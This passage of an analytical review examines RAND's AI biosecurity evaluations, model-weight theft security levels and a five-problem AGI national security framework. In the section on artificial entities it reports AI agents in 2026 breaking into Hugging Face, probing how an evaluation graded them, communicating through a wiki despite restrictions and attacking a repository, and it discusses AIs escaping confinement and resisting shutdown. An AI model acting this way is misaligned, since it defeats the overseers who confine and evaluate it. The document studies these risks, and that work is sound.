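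Newer evidence indicates that the null result from RAND's 2023 study of planning no longer holds for current models. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that in controlled trials, people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier model. The 2025 laboratory result may last longer, because explaining a technique is easier than teaching someone to perform it by hand. But AI has kept improving since then, and the next generation of tests gave the AI more of the work.

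### Tests of AI agents

Expert panels like the one in the red-team study are slow and expensive, so RAND looked for faster ways to test models. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used software to grade models' answers to biology questions and their instructions for common laboratory techniques. Cheaper grading lets researchers test new models as they come out, though it still measures only what a model can write.

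RAND then began studying *agents*, language models connected to software that lets them browse the web, run programs and carry out a task in many steps. CAST, the RAND center that operates Canary with METR, published two studies of agents in 2026.

In the first study, Brady, Lee and colleagues asked whether AI agents could turn a design on a computer into physical DNA. ThinkTankWeekly's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) dates the study to February 3, and a University of Virginia review, *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), describes it more fully. The researchers gave eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google simulated controls for a machine that makes short pieces of DNA. The agents had to design pieces that would join into a longer sequence. One target was the gene for a harmless protein that glows green, and the other was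 part of a virus.

Models released before GPT-5 tended to make the same small mistake, which would have kept the pieces from joining, though a person could fix it with a few lines of code. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro avoided it and reliably passed every check, including expert review. The researchers also tested a design for the glowing protein from an agent running on o3, an older OpenAI model. They had the DNA made and put into bacteria, and the bacteria glowed. The agent's written laboratory procedure needed only minor changes.

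This is a real advance on judging text because it tests whether the DNA works. But the demonstration used a harmless gene, a single method of joining DNA and materials that the researchers had chosen in advance. Four of the eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, refused every request that involved the virus, so their success was with the harmless target. Brady and colleagues warned against relying on these refusals because they had not seriously tried to jailbreak the models.

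The second study was about specialized programs that biologists use for tasks such as designing proteins. More than 1,100 such tools have come out since 2019, and most are hard to use without training. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents could remove that obstacle in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* Its funding came through the Audacious Project, Canary's main funder, so this was probably Canary work.

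Lee and colleagues first asked seven AI agents to choose the right tool for a job. Many scored around 80 percent when the question described the function needed, but all did worse when they had to work out what a realistic project needed. The agents then tried to run two of the tools on simple tasks. They often succeeded but rarely with perfect consistency, and many failures came from mishandling data rather than ignorance of biology.

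The researchers also varied the amount of biological detail in the instructions, to imitate users with more or less knowledge. More detail did not reliably help, and on one task many models seemed to do worse with it. Biological expertise may therefore help less in directing an agent than one would expect, since even an expert can't easily predict what information the agent needs.

Commercial models with private weights often refused the riskier requests in this study too. That protection depends on the company running the model, so it is much weaker for a capable model that anyone can download and modify.

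### How close the models are

In July 2026, Sella Nevo summed up three years of this testing. He told RAND that models "couldn't really do much" when the evaluations began, but that they could now work with cloud laboratories, where customers order experiments over the internet, to design and make a variety of potentially concerning products with no humans involved. RAND's tests showed the models "getting closer to being able to synthesize pathogens on their own."

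Nevo's statement goes beyond the two published studies. One used a simulated machine and people in the laboratory, and the other was done entirely on a computer. He may have been drawing on results that RAND has good reason to keep private, but outsiders can't check what "closer" amounts to.

Results from SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tests AI models, are closer to the published studies than to Nevo's broader claim. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared agents with PhD biologists who had programming experience. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures but had mixed results on work that required creativity. SecureBio concluded that AI was making some of the technical steps more accessible but not yet automating the whole process. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes agents that use protein-design tools well but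 apply their knowledge inconsistently over a long series of steps, which is very close to what Lee and colleagues found. The two groups are not fully independent, since Lee and colleagues thanked SecureBio for advice on evaluations.

The main comparison in the 2023 experiment was between people with AI and people without it, and neither of RAND's 2026 studies repeated it. The 2026 studies show that agents can do more of the work, so a person with an agent could probably do more as well, but they do not measure how much more.

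Steph Guerra, who worked on both studies, was more measured than Nevo in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (August 2026). She said AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast, but "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed." She was the lead author of a RAND report that month that proposed nine measures against AI-assisted attacks, including controlling access to sensitive information and materials, looking for signs of misuse, and preparing public health systems well enough to make an attack seem less worthwhile.

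Guerra also wanted tiered access to the biological data most open to misuse, so that legitimate scientists could still work with it. Much of that data is now free to anyone, and restricting it could slow medical research. Companies have started to restrict access to their models in similar ways. The same week, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. It said it was not making such abilities generally available in its most capable model.

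## Threat analysis of the theft of AI models

An AI company can refuse dangerous requests and restrict access to a model only while it controls the weights. A thief who copies them can run the model on other computers, where the company can't see the requests, and can retrain it to stop refusing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that the thief could also distribute the unrestricted version widely. If a future model can substantially help someone develop a dangerous pathogen, its safeguards will protect the public only until someone steals it.

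*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) examines how someone might steal a frontier model and how to prevent it. It ranks attackers from amateurs to the most powerful governments and describes a level of security to match each rank. RAND paid for the study with gifts from its supporters, and Matheny co-wrote the 2023 interim version.

### What a thief gains

Nevo and colleagues concentrated on weights because training a model costs far more than running it. They cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. They gave the cost of running a model as $0.0065 per word, but that figure should be per thousand words. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but could perhaps infer it from the weights. The thief would need chips too, so export controls on chips might limit a foreign government's use of a stolen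 model.

Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that they take up terabytes, so nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation. Copying that much data is hard to hide, and most people who work with a model need to run it but don't need to read its weights.

A theft adds danger only if the stolen model can do more than the models anyone can already download. Nevo and colleagues therefore left openly released models out of their study. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, closed models are still more capable on average, and a thief would not face the legal and commercial pressures that encourage companies to release models safely.

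### Thirty-eight routes

The team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. From these interviews and published sources, it listed 38 ways to steal model weights and sorted them into nine groups. These methods include exploiting flaws in outdated software, stealing passwords, compromising suppliers, bribery and armed break-ins.

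The team listed a route if it found evidence that the route had worked in a real attack on some digital system. It also listed new routes that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and a few that several experts said governments had used in secret. Readers can't check the secret ones, but leaving them out would probably have understated what intelligence agencies can do.

The experts then scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming that the victim was an average technology company with basic defenses. As in RAND's Delphi studies, they saw draft results and could argue for changes, though some of the discussion was face to face. The final scores are rough averages, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes.

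### Five attackers and five security levels

Each security level (SL) includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including many hobbyist hackers | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews, rewards for people who report flaws |
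| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Software that makes weights hard to copy, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable countries | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use, eight independent layers |

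The team generally placed each safeguard at the lowest level where an attacker could feasibly use the route it blocks. Eight of the 38 routes are feasible only for the two classes of state attacker, so a company that worries mainly about criminals may never have considered them.

The same country can belong to either of these classes, because the most capable governments can run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. A company choosing between SL4 and SL5 therefore has to guess how badly a government wants its model. Nevo and colleagues wrote that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attackers, but that people could only "plausibly" claim this for SL5, the highest level.

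Suppose an engineer with a grudge wants to copy a model and sell it. Protecting against this insider calls for SL3, because SL2 is not designed for insiders, even though the team considered them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. At SL3, few people could access the weights, and they would have to use software that lets them work with the model but not copy it. Sensitive actions could require a second person's approval, and automatic monitoring would look for unusual behavior. If the engineer got past one layer of security, a separate one should still be in the way.

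If a foreign intelligence agency recruits the engineer and supplies tools that exploit software flaws nobody else knows about, the company needs SL4, or SL5 if the theft is one of the agency's top priorities. At SL4, hardware rather than software enforces the limits at the most critical points. If the hardware let out only one megabyte per second, for example, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 12 days. A patient agency could wait that long, so the limit helps most if someone is watching for the leak.

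The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about what it would take to stop a government, so the scheme is least certain at the levels that matter most if a stolen model could cause a catastrophe. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether limiting the flow of data was very useful or nearly useless, and whether a company had to restrict access to a few dozen people or fewer.

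They did agree on the value of good basic security infrastructure and of *confidential computing*, which protects data while a processor is using it. In mid-2024 the team thought that confidential computing was not yet ready for everyday use but that companies could adopt it soon.

### Who uses the levels

RAND wrote in July 2026 that many frontier laboratories use the standard that Nevo's work set. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends security in line with RAND's SL2 for models that pass one threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and SL4 for models that pass a threshold for automating AI research.

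Google DeepMind follows the goals of RAND's levels but has not committed to the specific measures. Nevo and colleagues allowed for this by offering their lists as a starting point, not a compliance standard. But two companies could then both claim SL3 with quite different defenses, and an outsider would have trouble verifying either claim.

Official use in the United States is at an earlier stage. NIST (2026), the government's standards agency, scheduled talks in July on a RAND standard for SL3 and on a set of SL5 requirements from the SL5 Task Force. The same month it issued a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), with basic recommendations. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centers. Neither the talks nor the draft requires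 companies to reach any of RAND's levels.

### The level laboratories have reached

In April 2025, TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described an outside study that found the leading data centers vulnerable to sabotage and model theft. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the study, thought companies might end up with dozens of sites that they could never make secure enough.

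The most specific ratings came out on December 4, 2026, when the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Security at that level would keep out most criminals but not a capable government. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify its report.

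Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had described the assessments, saying RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. The complaint is reasonable, because many of the SL3 measures can't be seen from outside. But in its August risk report, Anthropic had called sophisticated insiders and governments using newly discovered flaws "out of scope" for its safeguards. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, had good enough security against them. So Anthropic and its critics seem to agree that a determined government could probably break into its systems, and to disagree mainly about how close the company is to SL3.

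These judgments are not entirely independent of the 2024 study. RAND wrote the scale and, according to Anthropic, did the rating. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who told the Financial Times that laboratories should do much more, was among the experts RAND thanked in 2024. Harris's study is useful partly because it reached a similar conclusion separately.

### Secure data centers and the theft of ideas

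In 2024, Nevo and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Two years later, RAND researchers thought part of the problem was solvable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on August 4, 2026, proposes SL5 buildings that only run trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most important components meet their specifications.

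The researchers wrote that builders could build these centers now with proven technology. The centers would have limited connectivity, unchanging software and tightly controlled entry, so the researchers recommended them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. They also advised builders to begin with detailed design and prototypes, which suggests that nobody had built such a center yet.

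Companies also do more with a model than run the finished version, and the 2024 study counted training and research among the settings where they must protect weights. If the laboratory that trained a model kept a copy on a less secure system, a thief could steal that copy instead. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, takes a broader view of what SL5 would require, including work on hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations.

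A rival could also steal the ideas behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's levels to techniques that make AI better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. They can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. The paper identified 44 ways someone could obtain them and recommended dividing up knowledge so that few people know everything. Unlike someone who stole weights, someone who stole a technique would still have to train a model with it.

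### How often thieves try and succeed

A threat analysis can identify the routes an attacker could take, the resources they would need and the rough cost of blocking each route, but not how often anyone attempts a theft or how often one works. RAND's scores estimate what an attacker could do in a single operation against an average company, and the overall risk also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts would be about 64 percent. Nobody has published the actual success rate or number of attempts.

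No cases of weight theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Nevo and colleagues cited leaks of models from Meta and Mistral, but a leak by someone who already has access reveals little about how well a company would resist a spy. The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence of safety. Government experts told the team that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by well-funded states. US spy agencies alone carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, though this count covers every kind of target.

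The 2024 scores are also becoming outdated as AI improves. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026) as part of a bug-hunting program (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026). Breaking into a company's systems doesn't necessarily give access to its model weights, but RAND's ranking assumes that small groups have limited abilities, and AI is weakening that assumption. Nevo told RAND in July that models able to carry out a whole cyberattack for an unskilled user might become widely available within a year.

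### Cost, speed and government control

Most of the measures in SL1 and SL2 are good practice for any technology company, so the argument about cost is mainly about SL3 and above. Google DeepMind has argued that for some dangerous abilities, automated defenses and society's adaptation could limit the harm from a theft, so stricter security would probably not be worth its "costs to innovation". This could be right for a moderately dangerous model, and the five levels let a company spend less on protecting one. The best reply is that some of the SL5 measures could take years and nobody can recall a stolen model, so a company that waits until it has built something dangerous will be too late.

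Tighter security can also slow research. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, said companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that such steps could delay better models. People in the industry often say that China would catch up in the meantime, an argument that Harris called "an illusion" in an interview with The Washington Times (2024). If China can steal the best American model, moving fast may give the United States little lasting advantage.

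That reply is more convincing for a country than for a single company. A company that slows down may lose customers to a less careful competitor, while much of the benefit of its security goes to everyone else. Google DeepMind similarly wrote that the whole field would have to adopt SL4 for models that automate AI research. This is a good argument for requiring security by law, which Neuberger supports.

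But the highest levels would give the government a larger role inside the companies. Nevo and colleagues thought SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies and protection equal to that for some of the government's most secret information. SL4 already includes vetting investors and occasionally testing employees' integrity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also limit researchers' travel and communication to guard ideas at the top levels. Scientists who value openness might refuse to work under such rules, and officials who control security could come to decide who may work on advanced AI.

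Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) accept a large role for the government in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*. They argue that laboratory security is a national security responsibility and should not be a private business decision. Rosen suggested a milder form of help, in which agencies share classified threat assessments and expertise with companies. Companies would keep more power under this approach, but they could still decide that the necessary security was too expensive.

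RAND's security levels are less reassuring to people who fear misuse by their own government, because Nevo and colleagues mostly assumed that a state attacker would be foreign and work in secret. They warned that companies would find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations at home.

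## AGI framed as five national security problems

Nobody yet knows what a thief could do with an AGI model. In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd tried to organize the possibilities into five problems in a short RAND paper, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*: wonder weapons, systemic shifts in power, nonexperts who can build weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities with agency, and instability. The next month, Mitre (2025) gave a Senate subcommittee a condensed version under the same title and suggested that officials use the list as a "rubric" for judging the Pentagon's next defense strategy.

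The paper is a conceptual framework. Mitre and Predd ran no experiments or surveys, so their work should be judged by whether the list of five problems helps people think more clearly about AGI.

### A plausible technology with no date

Mitre and Predd assumed that AGI might arrive, that nobody knows when, and that its consequences would be so large that national security officials should plan for it. They gave no probability. RAND had launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023 on the same assumption, and Mitre and Predd later argued that without it, the country risked being "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives".

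"Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems" compares two mistakes officials could make. If they plan for AGI and it never comes, they will have wasted some staff time, but if it comes and they have no plan, they will have to improvise during a crisis. This is a convincing argument for planning, which takes few resources. It's less convincing for expensive measures, because "plausible" covers both a 1 percent chance and a 60 percent chance, which would justify very different budgets.

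Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers who rank in the top 1 percent. The question is useful because people can answer it without first agreeing on what AGI is.

### The nuclear analogy and its limits

Mitre and Predd opened their paper with an analogy to nuclear weapons, a natural one at RAND. German scientists split the atom in 1938, and the next year Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that this could lead to extremely powerful bombs. By 2025 people were circulating modern versions of Einstein's letter, urging the government to build a decisive AI weapon before China did. Mitre and Predd thought the two situations differed because physicists could see a path from fission to a bomb and the leaders of the Manhattan Project knew what their weapon would do, while nobody knew what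 the next AI models would be able to do. They therefore saw no case yet for a similar crash program.

The US government ran the Manhattan Project, but it isn't developing the leading AI models, as Mitre pointed out in a video accompanying his testimony. Inspectors can count warheads more easily than copies of a model, and a warhead has no goals of its own.

Time may be the most important difference between nuclear weapons and AGI. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and strategists took many more to work out how to live with the bomb. Even so, President Kennedy put the odds of disaster in the Cuban Missile Crisis at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025). An essay listed in RAND's *Research and Commentary* warns in its title that the time allowed for adaptation in nuclear strategy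 "won't hold for AGI". It suggests that the United States and its rivals may have to arrange in advance to protect a freedom of action that people in the nuclear era took for granted.

Later RAND papers have kept the analogy but focus mostly on deterrence. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) applies game theory, which strategists had used to look for stable outcomes in the early nuclear rivalry. It models the race as a series of moves by the United States and China. This makes the assumptions explicit, but a model of two governments leaves little room for the companies that build the AI, or for an AI that acts on its own.

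### Wonder weapons

A *wonder weapon* is a new ability that gives whoever gets it first a decisive advantage. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in computer defenses that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike" that would leave the enemy unable to strike back through its own networks. The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike would destroy the enemy's weapons before the enemy could launch them. Mitre thought such an advantage could upset the military balance in key regions, spread dangerous abilities and speed up the race for AI.

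A strike like this would be very hard to carry out completely. Suppose the enemy has 20 separate ways to retaliate and the attack has an independent 95 percent chance of disabling each one. The attacker would have only about a 36 percent chance of disabling all 20. An AI might do better by finding a flaw that all 20 systems share, which is why a sudden discovery about widely used software would be so valuable.

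The enemy might also answer a cyberattack with missiles. James Fearon argued in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that AGI would not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. Goldstein and Salib argued in an article on LawAI's website that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not "rule the world," and if AGI undermines deterrence, it is a grave danger whoever wins. This is a good reply to people who think the race will settle everything. But Mitre's claim was more limited, and a country could gain a great deal in one region without ruling the world.

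A discovery in cryptography could have a similar effect. If an AI found a mathematical weakness in the codes that protect the internet, a government that alone knew of it and kept it secret might gain a large advantage. But if several laboratories are about equally capable, another may soon find the same weakness and warn the defenders. The advantage would then be brief if the defenders had replacement codes ready.

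### Systemic shifts in power

AGI could also change the balance of power gradually, through thousands of ordinary uses. Mitre cited the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose work on military innovation suggests that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it first. Mitre thought AGI might affect basic features of military competition, including the contest between hiding forces and finding them, the value of precise weapons compared with large numbers of weapons, and the choice between central and local command.

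The AI tracking of mobile missile launchers that worried Geist and Lohn in 2018 would help the searchers. But AI could also help the hiders by designing better decoys or planning routes that avoid satellites. Mitre did not predict which side would gain, and it's hard to see how anyone could without knowing which systems each military will buy.

If Horowitz is right, a country that reached AGI second could still become more powerful than the first, provided its armed forces and agencies learned to use it faster. RAND's 2019 study of the Pentagon had found unusable data, missing talent and an AI office without enough authority. Such weaknesses would then matter more than a few months' lead in developing AGI. A government worried about systemic shifts would therefore spend on training, data and procurement, while one worried about wonder weapons would want to reach the frontier first.

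### Nonexperts with dangerous weapons

Mitre's next example was an AI he called a "malicious mentor". Instructions for a dangerous weapon may already exist, but a nonexpert may not understand them or know which steps matter. An AI could explain the steps, put them in context and answer questions, so more people could make such weapons. Mitre illustrated this with malicious software and acknowledged that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one. He added that AI agents might start to do some of the work.

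This problem has the most experimental evidence of the five, though the results, described above, are mixed. Brent and McKelvey thought models could already guide motivated users, and they wanted better benchmarks based on the actual sequence of tasks in making a weapon. The problem also doesn't depend on AGI, since a model that was excellent at virology and poor at everything else could still be a malicious mentor.

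### Artificial entities with agency

An AGI might also become an independent actor in world affairs. Mitre imagined one with advanced programming skills that could "break out of the box", meaning escape the computers where its developers had confined it, and then operate across the internet. Such a system could be misaligned, acting in ways its designers or operators did not intend. An AI pursuing almost any task has a reason to resist being turned off, even if it does not value its own life, because it can't finish the task after being shut down.

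In 2026 the first part of this scenario happened with systems that need not be called AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in and were trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. OpenAI's agents also used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions, and attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious software. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention loss-of-control incidents at Anthropic.

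These cases are strong evidence that an AI can escape confinement while pursuing an assigned task, but weaker evidence for the extreme case in Mitre's testimony, a machine that resists its operators' efforts to turn it off. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the agents were bad at concealing what they had done and still far from causing serious harm.

### Instability

Finally, the race to AGI could itself cause a war. Mitre argued that governments' beliefs about AGI could become as important as the technology. Leaders who think a rival is close to a decisive advantage may build up their forces or attack first, and they may misjudge how close the rival is. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argued that the danger lies in the period before AGI, when nobody can tell who is ahead or by how much.

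This problem could arise even if AGI is impossible. Two countries that wrongly expect a wonder weapon could still fight over who gets it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a remedy modeled on nuclear mutual assured destruction, in which each country refrains from seeking dominance through AI because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr rejects threats to strike a rival's AI sites as unconvincing and destabilizing, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. He has a point about the threats, because they would have to deter progress in a laboratory, which is harder to notice than a nuclear attack. A government might therefore strike too early and start the war it feared, or wait for certainty and strike too late.

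### How easing one problem can worsen another

In a talk summarized in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could unintentionally make another worse.

Suppose the US government decides that a splendid cyber strike is the main danger and pays for a crash program to get the ability first. A rival's leaders must choose between waiting and sabotaging the program. Let *p* be the chance, in their view, that the program will produce a decisive weapon, and *L* the loss they would suffer if it did. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage would prevent this, and *C* the cost of the sabotage, including any retaliation. Sabotage looks better than waiting when

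*s* × *p* × *L* > *C*

In an invented example, *L* is 100, *s* is 50 percent and *C* is 20. If the rival's leaders think the program has a 10 percent chance of success, sabotage would prevent an expected loss of 5 units, less than the 20 they would lose by attacking, so they wait. Then the program goes well, and they raise their estimate to 60 percent. Sabotage would now prevent an expected loss of 30 units, so they attack. The program's progress has eased the problem of wonder weapons for the United States but worsened the problem of instability. In this example, the rival attacks once its leaders' estimate passes 40 percent, and that estimate may have little to do with how close the program really is to success.

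Wright (2026), in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one*, similarly argues that a growing American lead over China would increase China's incentive to strike first.

The crash program could also make a misaligned AI more likely. Miles Brundage, who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, argued that racing leads developers to cut corners. A developer who skips a month of testing to stay ahead may miss signs that the model is unsafe. Tighter security and secrecy around the program would keep the model away from terrorists, but would also leave the rival's leaders guessing about *p*, and they might overestimate it.

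Slowing down would calm the rival and give researchers more time to make AI controllable. But if the rival kept going in secret, it might get the wonder weapon first, and a country that also slowed its use of AI could lose ground through systemic shifts.

A few measures help with several problems. If the rival hardened its networks and arranged backups, so that a successful American weapon would do 30 units of damage instead of 100, sabotage would reduce the rival's expected loss by only 9 units even with a 60 percent chance of success, and its leaders would go back to waiting. Stronger networks would also be harder for an escaped AI agent or a nonexpert with malicious software to break into.

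*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and find ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it. In nuclear planning, to ride out an attack is to survive it and still be able to respond. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also makes resilience and risk management central to competition. Resilience works well against attacks that a country can survive, but it is a poor answer to an AI that takes control permanently.

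### Planning for the worst

Because the remedies conflict, a strategy designed for one scenario can go badly wrong in another. A government certain that AGI will produce a wonder weapon would race to build it, but would stop if it were certain that AGI would escape control. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) likewise argue in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that debates about AI rest on hidden assumptions about how the technology will develop, and that a good strategy must allow for several futures.

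In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) used recent history to argue for planning. George W. Bush wanted to reduce American commitments abroad until the September 11 attacks. The Arab revolutions pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow. Chorev and Predd argued that officials could foresee many of the forces behind these events but had mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms they might take. They thought that AI could force similar choices on leaders within the decade, perhaps within the presidential term, and that measures that seemed unnecessary in 2025 would look obvious in hindsight.

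These examples show that surprise is common and damaging, but not that better plans would have worked, since officials might have planned for a different attack or war. The title also goes further than the argument. Chorev and Predd asked leaders to debate AI strategies with humility and to prepare whether they were bullish or bearish about the technology. Assuming "the worst" doesn't settle how fast to develop AI, because the worst case for wonder weapons is that a rival gets them first, while the worst case for artificial entities is that anyone builds them before knowing how to control them.

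Contingency plans partly avoid this difficulty because a government can write one for each case and choose later. In his video, Mitre recommended plans for a loss of control and for a Chinese technological surprise. He also wanted officials to understand the current technology and to let military operators experiment with it, partly to look for paths to a wonder weapon. That last suggestion is sensible for defense, but a rival who learned of the search might take it for preparation to attack.

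Planning for AGI can also distract from AI that already exists. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary who sits on RAND's board, argued in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that relying on a future "messianic" AGI was a strategic error, because current systems were already making uneven but important breakthroughs. The break-ins of 2026 support his argument, since an agency that had waited for someone to declare AGI before improving its cyber defenses would have acted too late.

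### A list without weights

The framework's main strength is that it helps officials see what their strategies leave out, even without probabilities for each problem. An official who has thought only about beating China can go through the list and notice that the strategy would not help against an escaped AI.

Officials can't use the list of five problems to divide a budget, because Mitre and Predd gave no likelihoods, no ranking and no rule for deciding when to accept more of one danger in exchange for less of another. This fits their view that AGI is deeply uncertain, but officials need the most help with these trade-offs. The problems also differ in kind. Systemic shifts in power could favor the United States, while nobody gains if instability leads to war. Instability results partly from other countries' fear of wonder weapons, so listing the two separately hides how closely they are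 connected.

The five-problem framing is least suited to loss of control, which Mitre described as the extreme case within a single problem. A strategy that handled the other four problems well might look successful, even though loss of control could be the only failure from which humanity never recovered. By contrast, *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a workshop held by the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists six risks and marks loss of control as existential. That label is only a judgment, but it shows readers that some failures are worse than others.

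Mitre's testimony also leaves out the risk that a government or company could use AGI to seize power at home. His examples concern foreign rivals, malicious individuals and the AI itself. That focus is understandable in testimony to an armed services committee, but it makes his list of problems less complete than it looks.

### Too much AGI, or too little misalignment

Jon Lindsay, a scholar of technology and war at Georgia Tech, thinks national security experts take AGI much too seriously. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he rejects the premise of the RAND paper, though he doesn't discuss the paper itself. He put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". He argued that computers can't commit themselves to anything or care how a war turns out, so humans will still make the judgments that guide military decisions, however much AI helps armies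 observe and shoot. He also pointed out that AI companies and defense contractors profit from both fear of AGI and hope for it. He worried more about armies that trust AI too much, long wars that AI fails to win, and a financial crisis if the AI boom collapses.

Lindsay's forecast looks very hard to defend, given how much AI has improved across many fields in the year since he wrote. His argument about judgment also doesn't address part of what Mitre feared. An AI can find a flaw in a network without caring about the war, and its lack of human judgment might make it more dangerous. Lindsay's argument about incentives is stronger, because people can keep believing AGI is plausible however many predictions fail, and officials who accept that premise should ask who benefits from each new warning. Still, much of the framework would hold even if he were right about AGI. Systemic shifts come from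 adopting AI well or badly, which is close to his concern, and instability requires only that governments believe in AGI.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who see AI as a "normal" technology whose risks people can manage, accept more of the danger. They object to treating a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself, and recommend identifying specific risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and defending against each. On this view, "artificial entities" is too broad a heading to be very useful. They regard the 2026 break-ins as mainly a security failure, and think additional money would do more good if spent on controlling agents than on aligning them. They also admitted they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

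Their approach gives engineers something definite to do, but a list of known dangers may omit the one a capable AI finds first. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, disputes the claims that control is enough without alignment and that people can treat "speculative" risks as a separate, low-priority category.

CNAS (2026), a paper on what alignment research means for national security, provides a stronger reason to think the RAND framework understates misalignment. It warns that misalignment can emerge from training without any adversary and may get worse as systems become more capable. If so, alignment would also be a condition for solving the framework's other four problems. Governments would presumably use advanced AI to defend networks, screen for pathogens and watch rivals, and a misaligned system could fail at any of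 these while appearing to work.

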